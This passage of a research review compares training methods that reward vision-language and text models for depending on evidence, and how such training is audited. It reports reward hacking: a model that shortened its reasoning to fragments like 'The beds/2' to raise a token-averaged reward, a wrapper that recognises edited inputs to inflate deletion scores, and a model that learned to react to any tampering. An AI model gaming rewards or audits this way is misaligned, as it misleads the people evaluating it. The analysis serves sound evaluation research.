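| 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A difference of 0.1 nats raises the reward for a correct answer from almost nothing to almost the maximum, and a further 1.55 nats adds very little. The reward thus depends on whether the evidence matters more than the other regions, and hardly at all on how much more. Unlike PAPO's bonus, it gives the model no incentive to widen the gap without limit. The drawback is that the result can depend on small differences, and on a standard deviation estimated from only three regions.

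The evidence regions are object boxes from COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects. Annotators drew the boxes without seeing the questions, so a box may miss the part of the image a question depends on. On counting questions, hiding the box lowered the answer's score more than hiding other regions did in 63.4% of cases. On questions about whether an object was present, it did so in 55.0% of cases, not far above chance. Replacing the box with a random object's box cut the average margin from 0.268 to 0.015, so the signal does depend on choosing a relevant object.

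The most informative experiment trained Qwen3.5-9B in several ways on the same 15,314 examples. The original model averaged 62.5% accuracy over nine benchmarks. Training for correctness alone gave 61.2%, and training with the full reward gave 73.8%. Training with PAPO gave only 41.1%, as many responses got stuck in loops and 58% of them ran out of tokens. PAPO is sensitive to its settings, so a smaller weight might have avoided this.

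The 12.6-point advantage over correctness training partly reflects how badly that training went. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, the correctness-only model scored 36.0%, compared with 66.2% for the original model. That one benchmark contributes about a third of the advantage. The original model's reported score on VLMsAreBlind, a test of simple visual perception, is probably an error, because it is identical to that of a different, older model. Without this benchmark, the average gain over the original model falls from 11.3 points to 9.4. The gains on three other models were smaller, between 1.3 and 5.9 points.

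*Evidence-RL* also describes a version of the reward that the model learned to exploit. This version averaged the margin over every token of the reasoning instead of scoring the final answer. Connecting words depend little on the image, so the model could raise its average by leaving them out. Its reasoning on counting questions shrank to an average of 3.6 tokens, compared with 49.3 for the version that scored the answer. When asked how many beds were in a picture, it wrote "The beds/2". Its training reward was higher, but its average gain in accuracy was slightly lower (10.6 points instead of 11.3).

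### How the designs differ

*CFPO* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps PAPO's bonus but changes the edit. It finds the parts of the image that the question's words attend to unusually strongly, and replaces what the model reads there with an average over the whole image. The model's own attention therefore determines what counts as evidence, so if the model attends to the wrong object, the bonus still rewards it for depending on that object.

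Rezaei, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *CPPO*, object that PAPO's bonus is unbounded and that it applies to every token, including tokens in wrong answers. They make two edited copies of each image. One loses relevant content, and the other has only mild noise or a small change in brightness. For a given token, let D₋ be the divergence between the model's outputs for the original and the first copy, and D₊ the divergence between its outputs for the original and the second. The loss is

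−log[exp(−D₊ ÷ τ) ÷ (exp(−D₊ ÷ τ) + exp(−D₋ ÷ τ))]

where τ is a constant. The loss is small when losing content changes the output much more than mild noise does. It can't fall below zero, so widening a gap that is already large brings almost no benefit. The method applies it only in correct answers, and only to the tokens whose entropy rises most when content is missing. The mildly edited copy works as a partial placebo, but it disturbs the image much less than the other edit does.

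*CARE-3D* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to answer questions about a room from a given viewpoint. The agent calls one of four tools, which return evidence such as a list of objects, their directions or a cropped picture. The reward compares the log-probability of the correct answer given the tool's output with its log-probability given a fixed placeholder. Because the reward is based on the correct answer and not the agent's own, misleading evidence lowers it, which is not true of CIPO's score.

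*DeFacto* (2025) puts the edits into the training data instead. Yu and colleagues say it relies on curated counterfactual examples, and criticise the labour this takes.

| Method | What the program hides | Text it scores | Control within the score | Extra work in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPO | Random 60% of the image | Whole response | None | 42% more time per step (7B model) |
| CFPO | Image regions with high attention | Whole response | None | One more pass through the model |
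| CPPO | Part of the image | Selected tokens in correct responses | Mild edit | Two more passes |
| CIPO | Latest retrieved text | Next reasoning and query | None | 5% more time per step (7B model) |
| CARE-3D | Output of a tool | Correct answer | None | Two short scoring passes |
| *Evidence-RL* | Box around an object | Model's answer | Three regions of equal area | At least four scoring passes |

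None of the methods needs the edits after training. During training, PAPO adds 109 seconds to each step and CIPO adds 19. These times were measured on different hardware and tasks, but some of the difference probably reflects the designs. PAPO has to learn through the masked image as well as score it, and the scoring pass accounts for only about 50 of the 109 seconds. CIPO's steps already take about seven minutes, so its percentage increase looks small.

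CIPO and CARE-3D standardise scores within a group, which removes any effect of the edit that is the same for every response. This partly makes up for the lack of a placebo. It doesn't correct for some responses being more sensitive to disturbance than others, and PAPO's collapse suggests that a model can learn to write more sensitive responses.

The choice of text matters because written reasoning can replace the evidence. A model that has written "I can see three wheels" can answer "three" with the wheels hidden. Hu and colleagues leave the reasoning out of their comparison for this reason. *Evidence-RL* scores the final answer but gives different scores to responses with the same answer. In one example, two responses both say that a vehicle has four wheels. The one that assumes two at the front and two at the back gets a reward of 0.11, and the one that describes one at the front, two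 at the back and a spare gets 0.78. The printed formula would give identical answers to the same question identical margins, so the program presumably takes each response's reasoning into account. If so, accurately describing the evidence in the reasoning could make the answer seem less dependent on the evidence.

### Which gains measure evidence dependence

Most of the reported gains are in accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 53.9% accuracy when trained with GRPO, 54.6% with PAPO and 55.3% with CFPO. On other benchmarks, CPPO raised the same model's accuracy from 37.8% to 40.0%. Greater dependence on the image should improve accuracy, but so should better reasoning or more stable training.

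Wang and colleagues come somewhat closer to measuring dependence on the image by counting perception errors, which fell by 30.5%. On 60 questions where the GRPO model had misread the image, the PAPO model answered 41% correctly, misread the image on 24% and made a different kind of error on 25%. This is evidence that the PAPO model reads images more accurately, but it doesn't show how many of its correct answers it would still give without the image.

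CIPO's figures for evidence use come from a judge reading transcripts, not from direct measurement. The judge also rated 41.9% of CIPO's runs as driven mainly by evidence, compared with 29.9% for IGPO, a method that rewards each turn for making the correct answer more probable. An agent that has learned to mention its sources would look better to such a judge even if it already knew the answer, so the ratings can favor explanations that are plausible but not faithful. Guo and colleagues already compute a score with the retrieved text hidden, and they could have reported it on test questions before and after training.

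*Evidence-RL* includes results on FREAK, a benchmark that shows altered objects, such as a rolling pin with one handle, so a model that relies on what is typical will answer wrongly. Accuracy rose from 12.2% to 26.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the controlled comparison on Qwen3.5-9B, it was 18.7% after training for correctness and 23.1% with the full reward. These results are better evidence that the model uses the image than ordinary accuracy is, but the paper doesn't compare how much the original and trained models' answers depend on the evidence region. In one example with a blank image, the original model correctly answered that a cement truck weighs 20 tons, while the trained model replied that it couldn't tell from the image. That may be the right response to a blank image but, as with the all-black videos, it doesn't show that the trained model uses real images more.

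In the most direct test, Hu and colleagues edited the output of CARE-3D's tool so that the correct answer changed, and checked whether the agent gave the new answer. The agent's accuracy fell from 56.8% to 55.9%, while the accuracy of the model before reinforcement learning fell from 49.7% to 43.4%. Edits to irrelevant parts of the output left CARE-3D's accuracy at 56.8%. The agent therefore follows altered evidence nearly as well as the original evidence. But the comparison doesn't include a model trained by GRPO without the evidence reward, so the improvement may come from reinforcement learning in general. Reinforcement learning in general accounted for most of the improvement in the VisualFLIP experiment. On the main benchmark, the evidence reward added only 0.6 points to the accuracy of ordinary GRPO, and 1.0 when the training also made the agent try tools it seldom chose.

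## Whether the same edit can both train and audit a model

REAL, PAPO and CIPO all hide part of the input during training and train the model's output to change in response. An auditor checking whether the training worked will probably hide part of the input too. If the trained model's confidence in "Enrique Lores" drops sharply when the auditor deletes the PayPal press release, the model may have learned to take the name from the press release, or it may have learned to lower its confidence whenever text is missing. Training could have produced either behavior, so the drop doesn't show which one the model learned.

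Testing a model on what it was trained to do is still worthwhile. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah (2026) rewarded two models for disclosing inserted words and user opinions that had affected their answers. The models' scores on the measure used for the reward rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on tasks held out of training, so what they learned carries over to new tasks. But a high score can't show that the measure itself is sound, so Cheah also checked separately for signs that the models were gaming the reward.

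### The training label decides the deletion score

Two studies trained models on FEVER claims with some of the text removed, but labeled the shortened copies differently. Hase and colleagues kept the original label, which teaches a model to keep its answer when text is missing. After this training, the comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations fell from 33.9 to 22.1 points. Deng and colleagues used the label "not enough information", which teaches a model to change its answer. Their model lost 99.1% of its accuracy after the first deletion, compared with 10.8% for a model trained on the same repaired labels without the shortened copies.

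The deletions also differed. Random erasure often left some of the evidence in place, while Deng and colleagues removed exactly the sentences marked as evidence. Each label suits its own kind of deletion fairly well, but a later deletion test on these models will partly measure which label the trainers chose.

Suppose two fact-checking models both give "supported" a probability of 0.90 when they read the whole press release. After an auditor removes the sentences about Lores, the model trained to keep its answer gives 0.80 and the model trained to abstain gives 0.05. Their comprehensiveness scores, which measure this drop, are 0.10 and 0.85, although both models may read the intact press release in the same way. The larger drop counts as evidence dependence only if the second model keeps its answer when the auditor removes other sentences instead.

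### Raising the scores without changing the predictions

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how high a deletion score can go while a classifier's predictions stay the same. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise it.) They kept an ordinary BERT classifier and put a second BERT model in front of it to recognise edited texts. The combined system works as follows:

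- If the text looks intact, the original classifier answers.
- If the text seems to contain only the highlighted words, the system gives the original label a probability of 1.
- If the highlighted words seem to be missing, the system gives the original label a probability of 0.

In their example, a classifier gives a film review a 0.7 probability of being positive. Without the highlighted words, the probability falls to 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper replaces the 0.4 with 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the maximum for that review. The table shows the average comprehensiveness they measured when the top 10% of words counted as the explanation.

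| Explanation | Film reviews | Film reviews, with wrapper | BoolQ | BoolQ, with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the wrapper, random words scored higher as an explanation than any real explanation did without it. The F1 score on intact texts stayed at 92.4 for the film reviews and 58.4 for BoolQ. On two other datasets it fell by up to 1.5 points, presumably because the detector mistook some intact texts for edited ones.

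The detector classified between 77.5% and 99.8% of texts correctly after only three passes through the training data, so edited text is evidently easy to recognise. Developers wouldn't deliberately build a wrapper like this in ordinary training, but a model rewarded for reacting to edits could learn to recognise them internally.

*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes another way to raise the scores, which is to search for the best-scoring explanation without changing the model. Comprehensiveness depends only on the order in which an explanation ranks the words, and it adds up the effects of successive deletions. A beam search, which extends a few of the best partial rankings at each step, can therefore find a high-scoring order. Hase and colleagues got a similar result with their own search method, which reached a comprehensiveness of 72.8 points on BoolQ,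 compared with 55.8 for a random search on the same classifiers. Such searches are a smaller threat to an audit of evidence dependence than a model that recognises the edit, because the auditor chooses the evidence in advance.

Training the evaluating model on edited inputs doesn't remove the threat either. EVAL-X scores an explanation with a separate model trained on randomly masked texts, partly to catch explanations that merely encode the predicted label. Hsia and colleagues highlighted the ten words in each review most associated, in the training data, with the classifier's label. The separate model reached 83.7% accuracy from those words, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% to escape detection. Words such as "superb" might appear in a good explanation too, so this result is weaker evidence against EVAL-X than it looks. Their other trick, searching for any single word that made the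 evaluating model output the desired label, is harder to defend.

An auditor could probably detect the wrapper with a placebo edit that deletes random words. In the version built for random explanations, the detector was still right for 85.0% of film-review texts, so random deletions can be recognised too. A wrapper that lowers its confidence after both kinds of deletion would score about zero once the auditor subtracts the drop caused by the placebo. This check is less reliable if the model has also trained on the placebo.

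### Training against a placebo

Jin and colleagues did train on the placebo. Their audit compares log-probabilities under two edits, so they could turn the comparison into a loss for the same video models. For each training question, they score the annotated interval on the intact video, with the event's frames edited, and with the same number of other frames edited. As in DPO, let G be the rise in the answer's log-probability since the start of training. The loss has three terms:

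evidence margin = −log σ(β × (G_intact − G_event edited))

placebo contrast = −log σ(β × (G_others edited − G_event edited))

placebo bound = max(0, placebo drop − 1.25 × original model's placebo drop − 0.10)

The evidence margin is small when editing the event makes the answer much less probable than on the intact video. The placebo contrast is small when editing the event does more damage than editing other frames. The placebo bound is zero until the model's reaction to the placebo rises noticeably above the original model's. Another term, with weight α, trains the model to give the annotated interval on the intact video.

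The invented models below show why the loss needs all three terms. Each answer has 18 tokens, β is 0.1, and neither edit affects the original model. The falls are in nats per token.

| Invented model | Fall, event edited | Fall, others edited | Evidence margin | Placebo contrast | Placebo bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Reacts equally to any edit | 2 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 1.90 |
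| Reacts to any edit, but more to the event | 4 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 1.90 |
| Reacts only to the event | 2 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |

With only the evidence margin, a model that reacts equally to any edit scores as well as one that reacts only to the event. The placebo contrast penalises an equal reaction, but a model can still satisfy it by reacting to every edit and more strongly to the event. Only the bound prevents this. The reward in *Evidence-RL* has a contrast but no bound, so adding the same fall to every image region would leave its evidence margin unchanged.

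The real models behaved much like the invented ones. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,400 questions with α set to 0.5 and added the terms one at a time.

| Loss | Evidence drop | Placebo drop | Γ | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated answers only | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.09 | +9.4 |
| With the evidence margin | 2.44 | 1.65 | 0.54 | +6.7 |
| With the placebo contrast too | 2.80 | 0.49 | 2.05 | −3.8 |
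| With all three terms | 1.82 | 0.01 | 1.63 | +4.4 |

Training that rewarded only the evidence drop led the model to react to blacked-out frames anywhere. Neither of the usual scores would have revealed this, since accuracy went up and Γ was more than twice the audit's resolution of 0.23. Γ is even higher for the model trained without the bound than for the one trained with it. A better summary here is an index that divides the difference between the two drops by their combined size. It fell by 0.34 with the evidence margin alone, but rose by 0.11 without the bound and by 0.40 with all three terms.

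The loss of accuracy without the bound is less certain. When Jin and colleagues gave the different kinds of edit equal weight, the model gained 3.8 points without the bound and 5.4 with it.

The bound came from an earlier experiment with 16 small frames per video. Without it, the placebo drop of a Qwen model rose from 0.01 to 3.22 nats per token, and accuracy fell from 26.0% to 20.3%. In the three public models, the placebo drop rose to between 0.46 and 4.37 while accuracy improved. After the audit exposed this fault, Jin and colleagues made the placebo drop part of the loss. That was a sensible repair, but a low placebo drop is now partly a result of training directly on that measure. Testing whether the model's answers depend on the event therefore requires measures that aren't in the loss.

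### Tests outside the loss

Training used five edits: black frames, frames from another video, coarse blocks of colour, frames from elsewhere in the same video, and a changed frame order. The main audit uses the first two, so its headline figures come from edits the model was trained on. Jin and colleagues also tested edits that were not used in training. The values below are for the Qwen model trained with all three terms, measured on 200 or 600 test questions.

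| Edit to the event's frames | Γ |
|---|---|
| Shuffling patches within each frame | 1.52 |
| Freezing the video on the frame before the event | 1.19 |
| Grey box over the middle of each frame | 0.60 |
| Random noise, weakest to strongest | 0.28 to 0.85 |
| Blur, weakest to strongest | 0.25 to 0.97 |

Weak noise and blur leave the event largely visible, and they barely affected the original model. The small values for these edits are reassuring in one respect, because a model that had learned to react to any disturbance of the event's frames should have reacted more strongly. This model instead reacted more as the event became harder to see. After supervised fine-tuning alone, Γ stayed at or below zero for noise, blur, the grey box and the frozen frame.

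A new edit isn't always independent of the ones used in training, though. Blur resembles the coarse colour blocks used in training, and a frozen frame resembles a frame taken from elsewhere in the video. The tests on new edits therefore rule out a reaction to black frames specifically, but not every reaction to tampering. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) describes a similar problem in machine translation, where developers use an automatic quality metric to tune a system or filter its training data, and then evaluate the system with the same metric. Switching to another metric may not help, because most metrics learned from similar data and share biases.

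The results also held on new data. Γ was 1.50 on 600 questions about other videos from the same collection, and 1.21 when Jin and colleagues used another group's annotations of the original videos. On QVHighlights, a separate video dataset, Γ was between 1.06 and 1.58 for the models trained with all three terms.

The earlier test with two events, which checks whether the dependence moves when the question changes, is also not part of the training loss. Most of the models trained with all three terms passed it, but so did the model trained with the evidence margin alone, even though it reacted strongly to the placebo. Neither test can replace the other, because changing the question can reveal a reaction to position, while a placebo can reveal a reaction to any edit.

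Regenerated answers show that the training changed behaviour as well as log-probabilities.

| Accuracy on 1,000 questions | Original model | Trained with all three terms |
|---|---|---|
| Intact video | 48.9% | 52.3% |
| Other frames blacked out | 54.3% | 55.8% |
| Event blacked out | 17.0% | 8.7% |

Compared with the original model, the trained model does slightly better whenever the event is visible and about half as well when it isn't. Jin and colleagues also moved the event by swapping its frames with another block of the same video. The trained model's answers followed the event 6.1 points more often than the original model's, with an interval from −4.3 to 16.1. Supervised fine-tuning gave a similar gain of 7.0 points. So the new loss made the model's performance depend more on seeing the event, but there is no clear evidence that it made the model better at finding the event.

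### Declining to answer

Most of the rise in Γ comes from the model's decision about whether to answer. Jin and colleagues divided this rise among the tokens of the answer. The first token after the opening tag, which commits the model to a time or a refusal, accounted for 0.79. The opening and closing tags accounted for 0.86, and the timestamps for 0.07.

Declining is a reasonable response when the event is missing. The loss only makes the annotated interval less probable when the event is hidden. It doesn't name a refusal as the correct answer, but refusing is an easy way to lower that probability. It is even somewhat reassuring that the effect appears at the first token of the answer, because the model hasn't yet read the answer's timestamps when it predicts that token and so can't be comparing them with the damaged frames.

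But a tendency to decline has a cost. The model gave no interval for 4.3% of intact videos, compared with 0.6% before training. It also complicates the claim that the model's choice of interval now depends on the event. Three further checks suggest that part of the effect goes beyond refusals:

- Of the 108 questions behind one measurement of Γ, the model still gave an interval for 72 with the event blacked out. Γ on those was 1.02, compared with 1.62 on all 108.
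- When Jin and colleagues forced the model to give an interval, hiding the event cost it 15 points more accuracy than the placebo did, relative to the original model. The figure for supervised fine-tuning was 5 points, so perhaps a third of the effect comes from learning the task.
- They trained another version with the evidence margin and placebo contrast applied only to the timestamps. Its Γ was 3.17 on the timestamps and 1.52 over the whole answer, with about the same gain in accuracy.

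A fourth check was less encouraging. It measured how much the annotated interval's advantage over a fixed alternative interval shrank when the event was hidden. When the alternative was the original model's own prediction, the trained model scored 1.25 nats (uncertainty interval 0.16 to 2.26), which overlapped heavily with the 0.75 (0.04 to 1.37) of a model fine-tuned on 4,800 questions. This comparison was hard to pass because the original model's prediction was close to the annotated interval. When the alternative was the annotated interval shifted by its own length, the two models differed clearly, at 4.33 and −0.47. But a model trained by reinforcement learning for accuracy alone also reached 1.87, so this version partly measures skill at the task.

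A model can learn to decline questions without learning to depend on the event. RA-RFT, a public model trained to decline questions about events that aren't in the video, had a Γ of almost exactly zero relative to the model it came from.

### The cost in accuracy

With all three terms, accuracy rose by 4.4 points, less than half the 9.4-point gain from supervised fine-tuning on the same questions. Raising the weight α from 0.25 to 1 increased the accuracy gain from 2.1 to 6.7 points but lowered Γ from 2.03 to 1.03.

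The change in score also depends on the starting model. VideoChat-R1 lost 2.7 points, while TimeLens-8B gained 20.9. Much of that gain probably comes from a change in labelling style, since TimeLens-8B had been trained on labels unlike those in the test.

Jin and colleagues largely avoided sacrificing accuracy by adding the new loss, with a small weight, to reinforcement learning for accuracy. Across two seeds, the combination gained 15.3 and 15.9 points, compared with 15.9 and 15.8 for reinforcement learning alone. Its Γ was about 0.9, lower than with the new loss alone but far above the resolution. This is the strongest argument for training on evidence dependence, because the model became more dependent on the event and lost almost no accuracy.

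Depending more on the event might help a model cope when events fall at unusual times. Jin and colleagues tested this on 742 questions whose event times differ from those in the training data. Reinforcement learning gained 13.6 points on them by itself and 12.1 with the new loss. Supervised fine-tuning gained 7.0, and two seeds trained with the new loss alone gained 2.8 and 3.2. These results give no sign that greater dependence makes a model more accurate under such a shift. The dependence may still be useful for other reasons, such as avoiding answers that are right by luck.

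### What an independent audit should change

The same edit can be used to both train and audit a model, but an audit that uses only that edit mostly checks that the optimiser worked. The audit should also include at least one edit that was never used in training. The best edits for this leave the input looking natural but change the correct answer, like the press release with an invented name, so a model can't pass by noticing damage and abstaining.

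New audit data should differ from the training data in more than its questions. Jin and colleagues trained two models on 16 frames per video and audited them at two frames per second. Γ was only 0.06 for one and 0.23 for the other, although the second had trained on more than three times as many questions. Γ also varied with the answer format. A model trained on two formats had a Γ of 1.11 in one of them but 0.07 in a third format it had not seen. An equivalent audit of a text model would vary the prompt, the number of passages and how they are numbered.

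The audit should measure both behaviour and log-probability, and count refusals separately, because each score missed an effect in the Qwen model that the other detected.

Some tests should stay out of development. If developers keep adjusting the loss until a model passes a test, they have indirectly trained on that test, even if it never appears in the loss. The history of the placebo bound shows how easily a useful check becomes a target. A separate group could hold back some edits and questions until training has finished, and replace any that the developers later use to improve the method.

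The hardest case for a model trained on blacked-out events is recognising that an undamaged video never contained the event. To test this, Jin and colleagues paired each question's video with a description from a different video. After training on 4,800 questions, a model with a Γ of 2.77 gave no interval for 37.3% of these pairs, up from 27.5% before training. Some descriptions may have fitted the new video by chance, but the model still gave a time for most events that were presumably absent. When the training was combined with reinforcement learning, the model gave no interval for only 5.7% of pairs, compared with 28.8% for its original model. The fact-checking model that Qiu and colleagues trained on placeholders failed in a similar way when the evidence was on topic but incomplete.

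The new loss has also been tested mainly on one task, finding events in videos. Jin and colleagues applied their audit to slides, but only with models they had not trained for evidence dependence. A comparable experiment on text would be to train REAL with a placebo contrast and a bound, then test it on documents that never contained the answer.
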